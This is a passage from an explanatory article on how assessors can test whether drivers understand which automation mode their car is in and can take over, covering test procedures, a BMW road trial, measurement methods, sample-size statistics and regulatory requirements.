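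The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The system is still driving during a takeover request. If responsibility passed to the driver at the first chime, manufacturers would have less reason to make the next ten seconds safe.

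## Testing whether operators know the mode and can take over

A car can have clear displays, a sensible override and ten seconds' warning before a handback, and still confuse its driver. An assessor can only find out by trying it with people, and has to measure three things that do not always go together:

| What to measure | Question to answer about a Level 2 car |
|---|---|
| General knowledge of the modes | Does the driver know that Level 2 requires constant watching? |
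| Knowledge of the active mode | Does the driver know that the car is in Level 2 right now? |
| Behaviour that fits the mode | Is the driver watching the road? |

Andrew Monk separated the two kinds of knowledge in 1986, and researchers now call them Type 1 and Type 2 awareness. A driver may fully understand Level 2 but believe the car is in Level 3. Another may know the car is in Level 2 and still pick up a phone. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* therefore distinguishes mode confusion from *mode error*, which is an action that would suit a different mode.

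### A procedure for an assessor

A full test of a car could go like this:

1. Set the pass mark in advance, for example that fewer than 5% of drivers may mistake Level 2 for Level 3.
2. Use the manual and a trial drive to find the mode changes most likely to confuse people.
3. Recruit new and experienced users who had no part in the design.
4. Give them only the information that a customer would get, then test their general knowledge.
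5. Let them drive until the novelty has worn off, while recording their eyes, hands and use of the controls.
6. Stage one failure or takeover request that they have no reason to expect.
7. Pause at unpredictable moments to ask which mode is active, what they have to do, and what will happen next.
8. Play back the recording and ask them to explain what they did.
9. Count the people who were confused, and report the margin of error.

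The unexpected event comes before the pauses for questions because a driver who has just answered a question about the mode will probably monitor it more closely. Pausing is possible only in a simulator. On the road, a passenger can ask the questions aloud, although this takes some of the driver's attention.

### Finding the mode changes to test

Step 2 needs a method because a car with several modes has too many transitions to test each one in every kind of traffic. Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO designed one for approval authorities, which receive a finished car and its manual. They adapted ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed, so it fits cases where a driver misunderstands a working display.

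The assessor first lists the car's modes and every signal that can pass between car and driver, including lights, sounds, pedal presses and the position of the driver's hands. The assessor then copies each mode's operating conditions from the manual. The manual lists more than 30 for Personal Pilot, the Level 3 mode of the BMW tested. For example, the road must be dry, the phone connection must work, the car needs enough washer fluid to clean its sensors, and the driver must not wear gloves. The driver cannot see whether many of these conditions still hold, so a takeover request may seem to come for no reason.

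The assessor uses the conditions to draw a state diagram of the modes, then draws an *interaction diagram* for each transition, with columns for the automation, the display and controls, and the driver. Arrows show the signals, and boxes in the driver's column stand for perceiving, understanding and deciding. For every arrow, including those from the driver to the car, the assessor asks whether the signal might not be sent, might go unnoticed, or might be misinterpreted. A signal can also arrive later than expected.

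Each possible problem becomes a row in a *test matrix*, with columns for the starting mode, the action, the expected result, and the actual result. One row covered the rule that a Personal Pilot driver must sit upright. When the testers tried changing position, the seat would not adjust, and unfastening the seat belt ended the mode.

Drawing the diagrams is like the first steps of building a formal model, but the assessor searches by hand and then drives the car. The team tried the method on paper with a Mercedes EQS before driving the BMW on the road.

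### "Ready" and "ending soon"

The road test showed that the diagram for hands-off Level 2 driving lacked the step in which the driver lets go of the wheel. The step was missing because the manual described this mode as "automatically offered" when conditions were right, but did not explain how to start it.

Letting go of the wheel is a command only when the display shows "ready", and is otherwise misuse. A driver who learns the gesture without learning to check the display could let go at the wrong time. The manual's problem here was mostly missing information, but it also described the steering wheel lights incorrectly. According to the manual, green lights on the wheel would show both Level 2 modes, but when the testers switched this option on, the wheel lit up only for takeover requests.

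The other finding came in slow motorway traffic, at about 25 km/h, with Personal Pilot on. The car detected roadworks ahead and displayed a message that Personal Pilot was "ending soon". No countdown appeared, although the diagram drawn from the manual had included one. The driver took the message as an early reminder. When a sound and flashing lights then signalled him to take over, he did so promptly because he was already watching the road.

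Van der Ploeg and colleagues argue that a driver looking at a phone could have missed the message or assumed there was plenty of time. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a distracted driver. Adding the time left to the message would be an easy improvement when the car knows where the roadworks start. At 25 km/h, a car 300 metres away has about 43 seconds left.

Besides the accelerator that did nothing, a few drives turned up two problems that a check of the written rules could have missed. But the method identifies possible confusion without measuring how common or dangerous it is. Because it focuses on transitions, it may also overlook misunderstandings that develop while one mode stays on. The testers had studied the manual closely, which few customers do, and van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that an assessor's experience can bias the result. They suggest that an authority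 could instead ask the manufacturer for "irrefutable proof" that the possible problems do not occur. No trial with people can provide that, since a small rate of confusion remains possible even if no participant is confused.

### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questionnaire | Whether people understand the modes in general | Whether they know the active mode during a drive |
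| Rating of the display | How clear people find it | Whether they have understood it correctly |
| Questions in a frozen simulation | What people believe the mode is at that moment | Whether they would have thought about it without the question |
| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | Whether they take in what they see |
| Takeover test | Whether people respond in time and drive safely | Whether a slow response comes from confusion, tiredness or distraction |
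| Combined method | Whether knowledge and behaviour agree | Always why they disagree |

Ratings take the least effort of these. TNO has developed a nine-item questionnaire on whether a car's display is clear and unambiguous. To choose the items, TNO (2023) had 99 people rate six displays, and *Automated Driving System HMIs* reports that the resulting questionnaire distinguished clear displays from unclear ones with 23 participants. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, tested it in a driving simulator and added displays of intermediate quality. This is a more useful test, because assessors need little help to recognise a very poor display.

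When people rate or otherwise judge their own understanding, they cannot report a misconception they do not know they have, as Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*. The BASt participants who saw marketing-style names were wrong more often than the others but about as sure of their answers.

Questions with right and wrong answers avoid this problem. Researchers can ask them during a simulated drive by freezing the simulation, hiding the displays and asking which mode is active. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025), in *Who is driving?*, tried this for SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. They searched manuals and owners' forums for potentially confusing features of two production cars, then reproduced those features in a virtual reality simulator. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe the results as promising.

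The score needs a correction for guessing. Suppose that 70% of drivers name the right mode out of four. If *k* is the share who really know, and the rest guess evenly, then

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4 = 0.70

so *k* is 60%. Asking what the driver must do in that mode makes lucky guesses less likely to pass.

Behavioural measures avoid interrupting the driver but are harder to interpret. A confused driver's heart rate can change because of stress, for example, but heavy traffic can change it too. Eye movements can show that someone looked at the mode display, but not that they understood it. Pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator looked at a wrong mode and said nothing.

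Kurpiers and colleagues, who work at BMW, combine the two approaches. After an initial explanation, participants answer a questionnaire about the modes. They then drive in manual, Level 2 and Level 3, and the researchers compare how attentive they are in each. Comparing people with themselves makes sense because some look around more than others in any car. A driver who watches the road as little in Level 2 as in Level 3 is either confusing the modes or ignoring the difference. Participants also have to deal with a limit of the Level 2 system, and they answer a long set of questions after the drive.

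If a driver passes the questionnaire but neglects the road in Level 2, more teaching about Level 2 is unlikely to help. The researchers recommend measuring trust as well, since drivers who know their duties may neglect them because the automation has always worked. This takes more time, and someone still has to decide what to conclude when the measures conflict.

### Drivers who do not know what their car has

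Some drivers don't even know which systems their own car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American drivers whose cars, all from 2021 or later, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these drivers, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping.

Most people were confident in their answers, and slightly more confident about lane keeping, which they got wrong more often. Owners of newer cars did better, with the estimated share who were right about lane keeping rising from about 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models. Drivers who were unsure and wrong were especially likely to say they had never tried the system or had received no information about it. Those who were confident and right mostly said they had used it. A demonstration when the customer collects the car might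 help, but the survey could not test that.

The researchers took each car's equipment from a published catalogue and did not inspect the cars, so some answers marked wrong may have been right. Every car in the survey was supposed to have both systems, so a person who said yes to everything got full marks. This meant the survey could not detect drivers who wrongly believe their car has a system, which is probably the more dangerous mistake. An assessor's questionnaire should begin by asking which systems on a list the car has, and the list should include some that it doesn't.

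### Why behaviour can mislead

Plum and Shi (2025) argue in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that researchers can't infer whether drivers know the mode from whether they behave correctly, though research in this area commonly assumes they can. In their example, a driver in a hands-on Level 2 car answers a text message from their spouse. The driver may think the car is in Level 3, or may know the mode and consider the message more important. In the simulator study with coloured lights, most of the drivers who answered a text message in Level 2 and explained themselves said they had known they shouldn't.

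Correct behaviour can also be accidental. A driver who wrongly believes the car is in Level 3 may watch the road out of habit, or because something on the display caught their eye. Plum and Shi draw these possibilities as a tree that begins with a correct or incorrect mental model and ends with behaviour that does or doesn't fit the mode. Both kinds of behaviour appear under each kind of mental model.

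Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 drivers in Level 2 receive a text message:

| What the driver believes | Answer it | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The car is in Level 2 (80 drivers) | 20 | 60 |
| The car is in Level 3 (20 drivers) | 12 | 8 |

An observer who treats answering a text as a sign of confusion would report 32 confused drivers when there are only 20. Of the 32 who answered, 20 knew the mode, while eight of the 68 who behaved perfectly did not. If a better display halved the number of confused drivers, and confused and aware drivers each kept answering texts at the same rate as before, the number who answered would fall only from 32 to about 28 or 29. A small trial would probably miss the improvement.

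A driver's beliefs about the mode matter, even though it is behaviour that causes crashes. A Level 2 driver who texts is dangerous whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. A clearer label will not stop someone who already knows the rule. And a driver who watches the road out of habit, while believing that the car is in Level 3, may stop watching on a longer trip.

Plum and Shi present an argument without measurements, so they do not show how often behaviour misleads researchers. They recommend combining measures, as Kurpiers and colleagues do. They knew of no standard measure of mode awareness, and their *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving* (2026) was still in progress in April 2026.

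### How many people to test

In the Gothenburg road study by Kim and colleagues, five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which is 31%. If *p* is the share observed and *n* the number of people, a standard formula for the 95% interval, Wilson's, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 5/16, *n* = 16 and *z* = 1.96, the interval for the share of drivers affected runs from about 14% to 56%. The calculation counts the five drivers rather than the 11 times they let go, because one person's repeated errors provide little evidence about other people. The interval accounts only for chance and doesn't show whether the five were confused or experimenting.

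A result with no confusion at all is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of confusion is *p*, the probability that none of *n* people shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 people this is about 14%. Ruling out lower rates takes many more people, particularly if one of them is confused:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | People needed if nobody is confused | People needed if one person is confused |
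|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Comparing two displays is even harder. If one display confuses 30% of drivers and the other 15%, a study needs about 120 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated trials with the same people provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Lacuna Agency's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a British simulator study, had 97 participants with eight trials each, or 776 trials. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, those trials would provide about as much information as 776 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or 250, independent trials. This correlation is an assumption, and a researcher would have to estimate it from the data.

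All these figures apply only if the participants resemble the people who will use the machine. Testing a thousand of the manufacturer's own engineers would show precisely how those engineers perform, but the intended users may perform differently.

### Rare events, new users and long exposure

A silent failure that happens once in several months will not turn up during a test drive, so the assessor has to stage it. The first staged failure surprises participants, but after that they expect another. The collection *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, which includes the article by Kurpiers and colleagues, describes three studies of Level 2 drivers that had this problem. In the two simulator studies, the researchers varied the order of two kinds of failure to make them hard to predict. The third study used a test track with so little space that the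 failures always happened on the same stretch. Drivers soon knew where to expect them, and the differences in reaction time between the more and less distracting tasks became smaller.

The cleanest solution is to give each person one unexpected failure and recruit more people. If the budget does not allow this, the assessor should at least analyse each person's first failure separately from later ones. Dangerous failures should be tested only in a simulator or on a closed track.

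The new users in a test should include people who have hardly used driver assistance. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don’t know if I use it*, reanalysed the survey of 838 drivers about what happens after an intervention. About 11% of those who drove less than 5,000 km a year, and 12% of those without their own car, did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control, compared with under 7% of the whole sample. A study that recruits only car owners who commute, as the Gothenburg study did, can easily miss these people.

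Experienced users can make different mistakes. Someone who has driven another make may expect the same gesture to start the same mode. Novakazi and colleagues observed drivers, asked them to think aloud and interviewed them, and concluded that drivers' preconceptions about the automation were a major cause of errors with both displays tested. It makes sense to recruit some people who know a competitor's system well and analyse their results separately.

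Long exposure to automation may improve operators' knowledge while weakening their vigilance. Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, kept a record of driving a Tesla Model S for six months, and mode confusion was still her most frequent problem. This was partly because the automation lever sat just below the turn signal lever, so the car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes. An error rate can't be estimated from one driver's diary, but the diary shows that practice does not remove every error.

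To measure the effect of months of use, an assessor could lend cars to a large group of people and randomly split them into two halves. One half would face the unexpected failure in the first week and the other after six months. Testing the same people twice would be cheaper, but the first failure would change how they approached the second. General knowledge is easier to retest if the assessor changes the questions.

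### What reviewers require

The three industries with the most experience approving automation look for different things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews whether a control room suits the people who work in it. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes guidelines for reviewing the automation, with separate headings for displays, control, modes, levels of automation, automation that changes its own level, failures, and the fit with the rest of the control room.

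One guideline is to show the automation together with the equipment it controls. Suppose an automatic pump keeps a leaking tank full. The water level looks normal until the pump can no longer keep up, and the operators must then quickly work out whether the pump's control or the tank is at fault. Another principle is that when automation is becoming unreliable, it should report this early enough for people to get involved. A reviewer could reasonably have asked BMW how "ending soon" met this principle.

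In these guidelines, a mode is a different way of doing the same job, as when a navigation device plans a route for a driver or a pedestrian. A change in who does the work is a change in the level of automation. Anyone applying the guidelines to cars needs the guidance on both modes and levels, because a car's modes usually differ in who does the work. O'Hara and colleagues also caution that many of the studies behind the guidelines used students doing simple tasks, so a design that follows the guidelines still needs to be tested with trained operators.

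The American rule on airliner flight guidance systems sets requirements for the equipment, including that it indicate the current mode. Pilots could still fail to read an annunciator that meets this requirement, as they often did in the simulator studies.

United Nations rules for Level 3 cars specify the sequence of events, down to the number of seconds before a warning becomes more insistent, but are much less specific about whether drivers understand it. SWOV's *User-centred design for type approval of AD(A)S* (2022) found no clear specifications for good interaction between driver and car, and de Goede and colleagues wrote in 2025 that approval did not yet seriously take the quality of this interaction into account. According to TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), national authorities have to turn abstract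 European requirements into concrete ones themselves.

If the authority requires a display to be "clear", the manufacturer and the authority may disagree about what that means. They would have less to argue about if the authority instead required that no more than one of 93 first-time users in a trial mistake Level 2 for Level 3.
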